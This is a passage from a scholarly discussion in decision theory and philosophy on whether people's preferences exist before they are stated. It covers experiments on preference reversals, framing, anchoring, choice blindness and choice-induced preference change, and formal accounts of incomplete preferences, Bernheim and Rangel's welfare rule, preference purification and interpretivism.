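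The third experiment encouraged careful answers. Fourteen students chose from each pair three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last choice, and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. To set a price, each student named a figure, and the wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the figure, the student sold the bet at the offered price, and otherwise played it. Students did best under this rule by naming the lowest price they would really accept, because a higher figure could lose them a good sale and a lower one could force a bad one. Six of the fourteen still priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, and five did so sometimes.

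Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people process bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point and can compare the two bets feature by feature. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but 34 per cent of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the loss did not affect which bet they priced higher. The size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices.

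Economists were suspicious of the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the results confirmed it. Participants who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56 per cent of the time when no money was at stake, and 70 per cent of the time when it was. Economists have since disputed whether money made reversals more common, but reversals certainly still occurred when money was at stake.

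Slovic came to see preference reversals as leading evidence that people construct their preferences. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea in 1990 with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the third umpire's view often applies to preferences.

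The experiments don't quite show this, because they rule out a single ranking with random errors but not a single ranking with a systematic error in one of the tasks. A student might really want the safer bet but be bad at pricing. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel discuss a theory of this kind, in which large prizes stand out when people look at a bet by itself, so they overprice bets, especially riskier ones. This theory implies that people reverse less often when they have the other bet in mind. However, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, made the other bet easier or harder to remember during pricing and found no difference in how often people reversed.

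Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed eleven of the students who had reversed and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter described a way to exploit them. A student who prices the riskier bet at $8 and the safer one at $4, but prefers the safer one when choosing between them, should be willing to buy the riskier bet for $8, swap it for the safer one, and sell that back for $4. She then has no bet and $4 less than she started with, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. The other two students refused to change their answers and insisted that those answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed an answer may have recognised a mistake, or they may have formed a consistent preference under pressure.

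### The same operation in two wordings

Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1981 that a rational person's preference between two options should not reverse when the frame changes. They found that people's preferences often do reverse, in choices about money and about human lives. The next year Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Tversky tested this with a choice much like Chloe's. They asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation.

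Some participants read how many people out of 100 would survive. With surgery, 90 would live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 would be alive after one year, and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 would live through the treatment, 77 would be alive after one year, and 22 after five. Other participants read the same figures as deaths, for example that 10 patients would die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was the choice of 18 per cent of those who read about survival and 44 per cent of those who read about deaths, and the wording influenced doctors as much as patients.

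Each person read only one version, so the results don't show who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least 26 per cent of people would have chosen differently under the other wording. At least 38 per cent would have chosen surgery either way, because 82 per cent chose it under one wording and 56 per cent under the other, and those shares add up to 138 per cent. So a realistic group of patients includes some people like Chloe and some whose choice is as steady as Ben's.

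Even those who would switch may have had stable, more general wants. They might always have wanted a long life and dreaded dying on the operating table, and the talk of deaths might have made that dread weigh more. In Hausman's terms, they would have had the distal preferences but no settled final preference. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise another possibility, that a speaker's wording can carry information. For example, people tend to describe a glass as half empty when it used to be full. If Chloe took the survival figure as a hint that her doctor recommended the first treatment, she might have had a steady preference for following medical advice. This is less plausible for participants reading a questionnaire, though they too might look for hints.

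Framing effects have replicated well, although they may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, one group chooses between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, while another group chooses between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. An international team repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants in 2014 and found an effect about half the original size.

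### Prices from social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an obviously irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a box of Belgian chocolates and two bottles of wine. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one of them.

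Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The number affected the offers for all six products. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product in each pair they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

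Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her number is 25, her range doesn't determine whether she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, but she has to answer. If she says yes, she will also accept that price for the better wine, and her later offers for both will be above $25. Her answers are consistent with each other, but their general level depends on the number.

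To rule out ignorance about the product, the researchers also let people experience what they were pricing. In one experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched noise. The researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10.

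These results are a problem for revealed preference theory. A shopper who remembers her earlier answers and sticks to them could satisfy the theory's axioms even though an arbitrary number determined her first answer. The utility function that fits her purchases would then partly reflect that number.

The later evidence is weaker. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had very little effect on how people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect than the original. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides pooled the results of many studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found a moderate average effect. An arbitrary number probably shifts the prices people state, but it is unlikely to triple them.

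### Liking things more after choosing them

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing could change what people like. He had 225 women rate household goods such as toasters and coffee makers, let each of them choose one of two as a gift, and then had them rate everything again. The women tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and they have found it dozens of times since.

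The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. A woman who has turned down a good toaster can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good. According to self-perception theory, she instead infers what she likes from what she chose.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spreading could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. They start with an experiment on four-year-olds who seemed to like three stickers equally. Each child chose between two of the stickers, then between the rejected one and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, as if rejecting it had made them like it less.

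Chen and Risen explain the flaw by replacing the stickers with fruit. A child who slightly prefers some fruits to others could rank an apple, a banana and a cherry in six ways. Choosing the apple over the banana rules out three of them. The cherry is above the banana in two of the remaining three, so she should pick the banana over the cherry only about a third of the time. The researchers had expected children to pick the rejected sticker half the time, but they picked it close to a third of the time. When the experimenter gave children their first sticker instead of letting them choose it, they picked the other two equally often, as we would expect if they had revealed nothing about their rankings.

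The same thing happens with ratings. Imagine many people who rate two art prints out of 10:

1. Half of them truly value the first print at 7 and the second at 5. The rest value them the other way round, and nobody's values ever change.
2. Each rating is one point too high or one point too low, at random.
3. The experimenter selects the people who gave both prints a 6. Each of them has rated her favourite a point too low and the other print a point too high.
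4. They choose between the prints, and 80 per cent choose their true favourite.
5. They rate both prints again. The errors now average out, so their favourites get 7 on average and the other prints get 5.

The chosen print started with the same rating as the rejected one and is now rated an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points higher. An experimenter who didn't know about the errors would conclude that choosing had changed what people liked.

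Chen and Risen offered a proof that this would always happen if ratings and choices were imperfect guides to fixed preferences. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that it wouldn't always happen. Chen and Risen's result holds when the two first ratings are equal, as in the example, but it can fail when they differ. Suppose that everyone prefers the first print by a tiny amount, but the experimenter selects people whose errors put it two points ahead. On the second rating, that lead will almost vanish. If 60 per cent choose the first print, their chosen print will lose about two points relative to the other. The remaining 40 per cent choose the second print, which will gain about two points relative to the first. The average change in favour of the chosen print is therefore about −0.4 points. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that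 the old experiments were badly designed but still informative, since errors alone needn't have produced spreading so consistently.

Chen and Risen also ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. Eighty people ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and half chose after both. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second. Choosing can't have caused the change in the second group, because those people hadn't chosen yet. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In a second study, with 100 people who each expected to take home the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

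That second result did not rule out a real effect, and later researchers found one. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies designed to avoid the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium, and no sign that journals had published only studies that found an effect. One such design, from Tali Sharot and colleagues, tricks people into believing they made a choice that the experimenter made for them. Their preferences can't influence which item counts as chosen, yet they still come to like that item more.

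The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large online experiment on risky bets with real money at stake. The researchers made one option in each early choice plainly better than the other, so people's picks revealed nothing about their tastes. Later choices showed that people had not come to favour the options they had picked. Someone who chooses a bet because it obviously pays more has little to reconsider, but choosing between two holidays may lead her to think about each in a new way. This would fit the alternative to dissonance that Lee and Holyoak (2023) defend, in which people refine their view of what the options are worth as they deliberate.

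In nearly all these studies, participants rated the items before choosing. The studies therefore show that choosing can shift an existing preference between things a person likes about equally, but not that the person had no preference beforehand.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick in 2005 to test how well people know their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one, and asked the participant to explain the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later repeated the trick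 with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who also missed most of the swaps.

Johansson, Hall and others (2013) later tested whether the false feedback also changes what people like. Participants chose from the same pairs of faces a second time and rated each face separately. They became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected, and they rated it as more attractive. Because the experimenter decides which photographs to swap, the result largely avoids Chen and Risen's objection. Some selection remains, since people are probably most likely to miss a swap when they barely preferred one face to the other, and in those cases they might have chosen differently the second time anyway.

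Choice blindness is strong evidence that people can invent reasons for a preference and believe them, but weaker evidence that they had no preference when they first chose. Someone may pick a face because she finds it more attractive and then lose track of which one she picked. So if Ana says she likes the window because of the view, we should be less sure that the view is the reason than that she likes the window.

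### Preferences that experience uncovers

Plott, who had helped confirm preference reversals, interpreted them differently from Slovic. His discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, is that people have stable, consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, as people do in most laboratory experiments, but with experience their choices come to reflect what they want.

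This predicts that reversals will fade as people learn. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals became less common in that study. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before deciding anything. Among those who then chose the safer bet, the average price for it rose above the average price for the riskier one. Reversals in the usual direction became rarer but were still more common than reversals in the other direction.

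A 2009 experiment by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer was more troubling for Plott. As people gained experience in one kind of repeated auction, the usual reversals faded but the opposite kind appeared, so their choices and prices still disagreed.

People may become consistent because experience uncovers their preferences, as Plott proposed, or because they remember their first answer and build on it, as Ariely and colleagues proposed. Only Plott's hypothesis predicts that people who start from different arbitrary numbers will end up with similar prices. In the original noise experiments, the prices stayed apart even after people had heard the noise repeatedly. This was a good argument against Plott in 2003, but the smaller effects in later replications have weakened it.

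Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher who had discovered some of the effects of context on choice, also thinks the case that preferences are constructed has gone too far. In 2008 he argued that people have inherent preferences, which are lasting tendencies to like or dislike things, including things they have never tried. Someone might love a food that nobody has invented yet. Experimenters tend to miss these preferences because they study the moment of choice, often between carefully balanced options, and not how people feel after living with what they chose. A person may choose a medium-firm pillow because it was the middle option in the shop, then find at home that she can't sleep on it.

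Simonson and Aner Sela reported in 2011 that identical twins were more alike than other twins in several tastes, including their liking for jazz, mustard and hybrid cars. Identical twins share more of their genes, which suggests that some tastes are partly genetic. Nobody inherits an opinion about hybrid cars, but people could inherit a tendency to react to certain features. That tendency may be only a readiness to form the preference later, much as unfired clay is ready to become fragile once fired.

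### Brain activity before a choice

If preferences exist before choices, it might be possible to detect them in the brain. In 2014, Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tried this by scanning people's brains while they looked at pictures of snacks, without asking them to choose. The participants later chose between the snacks. The researchers built a statistical model of how brain responses were related to choices and used it to predict choices that were not used to build it, including choices about new snacks and by new groups of people. The predictions were far from perfect but better than chance.

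Earlier work suggests that brain activity can help predict people's choices even when they aren't paying attention to the options. In 2010 Anita Tusche, Stefan Bode and John-Dylan Haynes showed people pictures of cars, sometimes while they were busy with a different task. In both conditions, brain activity helped predict which cars the participants later said they might buy.

These studies are evidence against the view that a person evaluates something only when someone asks her to choose. But the participants were looking at pictures of the snacks and cars during the scan, so their brains may have been recalling old evaluations or producing new ones. The predictions would work equally well either way.

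This gap leaves room for the view of the psychologist Nick Chater, who goes further than Slovic. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that we have no store of beliefs and desires beneath our conscious thoughts. In his view, people improvise each thought as they need it, and seem consistent because they draw on memories of earlier improvisations. Chater was one of Johansson's co-authors on the follow-up to the face experiment, and choice blindness fits his theory well. If people made choices by consulting a stored preference, we might expect them to consult it again when asked for reasons, and to notice that the face was wrong.

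Chater's theory is also consistent with the brain scans, since a person could improvise a reaction to a snack as soon as she sees it. It has more difficulty explaining reactions that are steady from the start. Ben has never thought about skydiving, so he can't be copying an earlier thought about it, yet he would refuse however the offer was worded. Chater could reply that Ben improvises from memories of ladders and balconies, or that his body reacts to heights in the same way each time. On either account, something lasting in Ben makes his answer predictable. A functionalist or a defender of dispositions might call that a preference, or at least part of one.

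The same is true of Ana. On Chater's theory, she has memories of wishing for the window seat, and these will lead her to wish for it again. But a memory that lasts for years, favours one seat, and makes her choose it does what functionalists say a preference does. Chater has a good case against the idea that the mind holds a complete list of wants before anyone asks about them, but a weaker one against the idea that Ana wants the window seat.

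### Which wants the experiments cover

The evidence for construction is strongest where the options are closely matched, unfamiliar, or hard to express on the experimenter's scale. The bets in Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs were worth almost the same, and neither cancer treatment was better at every stage. Chloe's choice resembles these cases because she doesn't know the treatments, each has an advantage, and her doctor can make either advantage stand out.

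Ben's choice has none of them, because his fear leaves the wording little influence over what he chooses. The experiments give no reason to doubt that his refusal is predictable. They can't settle whether to call the basis of his refusal a preference, because everyone agrees that he would refuse.

Ana's case is more complicated, because she could have a settled ranking without a settled price. Like the students who were sure they preferred the keyboard to the trackball, she may be certain she prefers the window but have no idea whether it is worth £5 or £25 to her. If an airline asked her to name a figure, she might form one only then, and a suggested price on the screen might influence it. If she liked the two seats almost equally, being given the aisle and told she had chosen it might even change which one she preferred. But that would change a want she already had, and it would be less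 likely the more she cared about the window.

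## What it means for a preference to be partly indeterminate

Most people's preferences are probably like Ana's, definite in some comparisons, such as between two seats, but not in others, such as between a seat and a sum of money. To describe such preferences, we need to say what is true of a person when she has no definite preference between two options, and how anyone could tell that she lacks one rather than that she has one but hasn't shown it.

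### Five explanations for the same hesitation

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. Flat A is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but it is far from nature. Flat B is large and close to nature, with a long commute and tacky fixtures. Suppose a renter hesitates, says she doesn't know, and eventually picks flat B. At least five different things could be true of her:

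- Unknown preference: she prefers B, but nobody has found this out, perhaps not even her.
- Indifference: she ranks the flats exactly equal.
- Incomplete preference: she prefers neither flat, and she isn't indifferent.
- Indeterminate preference: no fact settles whether she prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent.
- Changing preference: she prefers B today but may prefer A next month.

The claim that she prefers flat A is false if her preference is incomplete, but neither definitely true nor definitely false if her preference is indeterminate.

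A landlord could tell most of these apart by taking €1 a month off one rent, then off the other instead, and repeating both offers a month later. The table shows what the renter would pick, assuming she notices the euro and wants to keep it.

| | €1 off flat A | €1 off flat B | Same two offers next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown preference for B | B | B | B both times |
| Indifference | A | B | A, then B |
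| Incomplete preference | Either | Either | Either |
| Indeterminate preference | Either | Either | Either |
| Changing preference | B | B | Possibly A both times |

A renter who is indifferent between A and B will choose whichever is discounted, because any improvement breaks a tie. A renter who prefers B by more than a euro will choose B with or without a one-euro discount on A, and only waiting will show whether her preference lasts. If a renter's preference is incomplete or indeterminate, the discount may make no difference. No pattern of choices can distinguish an incomplete preference from an indeterminate one, so the case for either has to rest on philosophical argument.

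The other tests can also fail. A renter with no preference might seem to have one because she always takes the flat she saw first, or remembers her last answer and repeats it. A preference that changes may also have been unsettled to begin with. Thoma suggests that a bad journey home, or pictures of nature on the estate agent's wall, might lead someone to form a definite preference for the day, and she might then pay an extra euro for the flat she prefers. Failing to find a preference also doesn't prove that there is none. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If preferences are like that, the ones that seem indeterminate are definite but unknown.

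Thoma gives two reasons to expect real gaps in people's preferences. First, some desires are vague. A renter may want a tasteful flat, but replacing one ornate golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so there is no clear point at which she gets what she wants. Second, there may be no exact trade-off between desires that are each exact. The renter may like every extra square metre and dislike every extra minute on the train, yet nothing in her may determine how many extra square metres make up for ten more minutes of travel.

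### Using several utility functions

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might not always be able to decide which of two options she prefers. They suggested that utility would then need several dimensions, but didn't work out the details. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) drops the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. It represents a person's preferences with a single utility function that agrees with every preference she has, but nobody can tell from a single function which pairs she can't compare.

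Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the gaps by using a set of functions, U. For any two lotteries p and q, their rule is

$$p \succcurlyeq q \text{ if and only if } E_p(u) \geq E_q(u) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Here $E_p(u)$ is the average utility of p's prizes according to u, weighted by their probabilities. The person strictly prefers p to q if p's average is at least as high as q's under every function and higher under at least one. She is indifferent if the two averages are equal under every function. If p's average is higher under some functions and q's is higher under others, she has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either.

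Dubra and colleagues prove that a set like this exists for any transitive preferences that satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if she prefers p to q, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change that. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in her preferences as the probabilities change gradually. These are the usual assumptions of expected utility theory, minus completeness and with a slightly stronger continuity condition. The proof covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones.

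Suppose two functions represent the renter's preferences, one giving more weight to space and the other to the commute. Flat A-plus is flat A with a small discount.

| | Flat A | Flat A-plus | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space function | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Commute function | 6 | 7 | 5 |

She doesn't prefer A to B, because the space function ranks B higher, and she doesn't prefer B to A, because the commute function ranks A higher. It is tempting to say that she must be indifferent. The small-improvement argument shows that she isn't:

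1. She prefers A-plus to A, since 4 is more than 3 and 7 is more than 6.
2. She does not prefer A-plus to B, since the space function gives A-plus only 4 and B 5.
3. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A-plus to B, because an improvement on one of two tied options beats the other.
4. She is therefore not indifferent between A and B.

In real life, steps 1 and 2 would also be true of someone who preferred B by more than the discount was worth, so the landlord has to try the discount on both flats. Thoma makes a related point about a building with flats of many sizes. Suppose a renter is indifferent between a flat elsewhere and a small one in this building. If she cares about size and nothing else differs, she would prefer any larger flat in this building to the one elsewhere. It is hard to believe that there is always one exact size at which she is indifferent.

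A single function would hide the gap. The plain average of the two functions gives A 4.5, B 5 and A-plus 5.5, so it ranks A-plus above B. An average with 80 per cent of the weight on the space function gives A 3.6, A-plus 4.6 and B 5, so it ranks B above A-plus. Both averages rank A-plus above A, as she does, but their rankings of A-plus and B come only from the weights.

She can still have a preference in some comparisons involving flat B. A lottery with an even chance of A or B scores 4 on the space function and 5.5 on the commute function, while A-plus scores 4 and 7. She therefore prefers A-plus to the lottery, even though she has no preference between A-plus and B. If she has to choose between A-plus and B, her answers may vary. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an AI system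 learning from such forced choices would model her as less than fully rational.

### Parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. In 1997, John Broome argued that these cases involve vagueness. In 2002, Ruth Chang argued that two things can be "on a par", a fourth way to compare besides one being better, the other being better, or the two being equal. Both were writing mainly about what is better, but their arguments also apply to preferences if a preference is a person's own evaluation.

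Chang's argument can be adapted to the flats by starting with flat A at an absurdly high rent, so that it is clearly worse than flat B, and lowering the rent a little at a time to the actual figure. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the flats must still be comparable at the actual rent. Neither is better, and the small-improvement argument shows that they aren't equal, so they are on a par. On this view, the renter has an attitude towards the pair that favours neither flat.

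The weak point in the argument is the claim that a small change can't matter. Similar reasoning would imply that nobody could make a tacky flat tasteful by replacing its fixtures one at a time.

Broome's argument also uses a series of small changes. Suppose the landlord gradually increases the discount on flat A. At first the renter prefers B, and by the end she prefers A, with a stretch in between where neither seems true. It is hard to believe that this stretch has exact limits. But if she definitely preferred neither flat in the middle of it, then near the top there would be some discount at which it was false that she preferred B and not quite false that she preferred A. Broome holds that in such a case A has the advantage, so it is simply true that she prefers A. This would give the stretch a sharp upper limit. To keep its limits vague, we have to say that it is vague throughout the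 stretch which flat she prefers.

The principle about advantage is doubtful. Suppose it is false that flat B is much cheaper than flat A, and borderline whether A is much cheaper than B. It doesn't follow that A is much cheaper than B. Broome could reply that "much" sets a threshold, whereas any overall advantage is enough to make something better. But that reply helps only if one option has an overall advantage, and someone who believes in incomplete preferences denies that this is always so.

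Both sides can use the same set of utility functions, but they interpret it differently. If the renter's preferences are incomplete or the flats are on a par, the whole set describes her. Since only some of the functions rank A-plus above B, it is false that she prefers A-plus. If her preferences are vague, each function is one acceptable way to make them exact. A claim about her is true if it holds on every function, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate.

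The small-improvement argument proves less on the vague reading, because step 2, the claim that she does not prefer A-plus to B, is now unsettled. If we also accept the average that puts a third of the weight on the space function, flats A and B both score 5 on that average. It is then unsettled whether she is indifferent between them, and the argument shows only that she isn't definitely indifferent.

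This dispute has limited bearing on unexpressed wants because, on either reading, until someone asks the renter which flat she wants, she has no settled preference for A or for B that anyone could discover.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

An economist who wants to use people's choices without filling in their gaps can follow a rule that Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose. On this rule, x counts as strictly better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. In symbols,

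$$x\,P^*\,y \text{ if and only if } y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x \text{ and } y \text{ in } X.$$

Here X is the set of options, d is the frame, and C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from X in that frame.

To apply the rule, an economist has to separate features of the options from features of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses it, so it is a feature of the option. The time at which a person decides, or an arbitrary number she saw beforehand, is a feature of the frame. By this test, the doctor's wording is part of the frame of Chloe's decision, because it doesn't change what either treatment would do to her.

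Suppose that Chloe would take either treatment rather than go without, under both wordings. We can represent her choices with one utility function for each wording:

| | First treatment | Second treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival wording | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Death wording | 2 | 3 | 1 |

She never chooses no treatment when a treatment is available, so both treatments count as better than nothing. But she chooses each treatment over the other under one of the wordings, so neither counts as better than the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if choices in each frame maximise some utility function, and every frame can occur with every set of options, then one option counts as better than another exactly when it ranks higher under every function. Apart from how it treats ties, this is the same rule that produced the renter's gap, with functions for frames instead of functions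 for space and the commute.

The rule never produces a circle. If it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because each would have a better alternative, but she has to choose something. The rule can still leave some pairs unranked, even when the frame stays the same. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, but picks tea when all three are available. The rule then ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, but it ranks neither tea nor juice above the other.

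Bernheim and Rangel define what is better for someone directly by her choices, rather than using those choices to discover what she really wants, so a gap in their ranking doesn't prove a gap in her preferences. If Ana once pressed "aisle" by mistake because she was flustered, the rule as stated would no longer count the window as better for her. They therefore allow economists to leave out some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or someone was manipulating her. Ana's mistake could be left out for this reason. But both of Chloe's wordings are accurate, and unless one of them leads her to misunderstand the figures, there is no obvious reason to leave out her choice under either one.

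The opposite mistake is also possible. In a town where every doctor quotes survival rates, the rule would count the first treatment as better for Chloe. Agreement across frames is therefore less informative when the range of frames is narrow.

### Whether a consistent chooser lies underneath

Many behavioural economists would fill Chloe's gap by preference purification, which means looking for consistent preferences beneath inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a household pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy, a list of prices is enough to show the mistake. But they argue that there is no such standard for many choices that depend on context.

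They consider Joe, who buys whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, judge decisions like Joe's by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* gives all of these to an imaginary double of Joe called SuperReasoner. The argument runs as follows:

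1. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, so he also feels drawn to whichever food is more prominent.
2. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health.
3. If nothing else settles it, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the more prominent food.
4. Someone who reasons perfectly can therefore still make choices that depend on the display.

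If rationality did require SuperReasoner to have a fixed preference, he could adopt one arbitrarily. But that choice wouldn't show what Joe had wanted all along.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, faced a similar problem. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His theory ruled out holding both preferences, but he could have made them consistent by reversing either one. After picturing the gambles as a lottery with numbered tickets, he reversed the second and said he had corrected an error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Savage had found preferences he could accept, but had not shown that they were the only correct ones.

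Hausman defends purification in *On the Econ within* (2016) with the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets them afterwards. He argues that we can say she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational without believing in a hidden chooser inside her. We only have to ask which preference fits best with her other attitudes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that this still assumes an inner rational agent. Hausman seems to be right about the sugar binges, though, because the woman's concern for her health and her regret are ordinary states of mind that she already has.

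Thoma develops the most plausible version of this reply and then shows its limits. On this version, purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given her desires and commitments, and she need not have them already. Thoma grants that people ought to fill the gaps in their preferences, because gaps can lead to losses. For example, the renter might swap flat A-plus for flat B, since she doesn't prefer A-plus, and later swap flat B for flat A, since she doesn't prefer B. She would then have flat A without the discount, which is worse than what she started with. (She could also avoid this loss by refusing all swaps.)

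Even if she ought to fill the gap, there may be more than one right way to fill it. Thoma's term for inferring that there is only one is "the precision fallacy". The woman who regrets her sugar binges has other attitudes that count in favour of fruit, but the renter's desires for space and a short commute may leave more than one ranking open, and so may Chloe's wish for a long life and her dread of dying during treatment. If so, an adviser who picked one ranking for them would be adding to what they want.

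Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. Economists modelling unemployment might assign every job seeker one home, although some people have two and others have none. They can do this without claiming to have discovered where each person really lives. Similarly, a hospital could assign Chloe a complete ranking for planning purposes without claiming that she already had it.

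### Settled and unsettled pairs in the same person

Economists can conclude that a person has some preferences without assuming she has a complete hidden set. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The median was $7.12 among other students who already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it. If one student would give both answers, depending on the question, she would take the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug in both tasks. But she would take $5 over the mug when choosing, and turn down $5 for it when selling. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, she has a ranking of the mug against $2 and against $10, but not against $5.

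Similarly, Ana may be willing to pay £1 for the window but not £200, and have no settled answer at £15. Ben would choose almost any dinner over skydiving, but he may have no preference between two particular restaurants. Chloe definitely prefers being treated to going without, so a doctor who assumed this before asking her would be right about what she already wants. The doctor would be wrong to assume that she already prefers one of the two treatments.

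## Inferring and predicting wants that nobody has stated

A doctor who assumes that Chloe would rather have treatment than go without is inferring a want she hasn't stated. Friends do the same when they choose presents, and so do AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. On the natural view, the inference is a way to discover a want that already exists. Some philosophers think instead that wanting something consists in being best interpreted as wanting it.

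### Wants as what the best interpretation ascribes

Philosophers call this view interpretivism. In his 1974 article "Radical Interpretation", Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Karl's movements fit many combinations of beliefs and desires. If he walks to the fridge, he may want a beer and think there is one inside, or he may want to avoid beer and think it is all in the living room. Lewis narrows the choice by requiring that Karl's behaviour mostly make sense given his beliefs and desires, and that someone with his history could reasonably have them. He thought these requirements were part of our idea of what beliefs and desires are, not just advice for interpreters.

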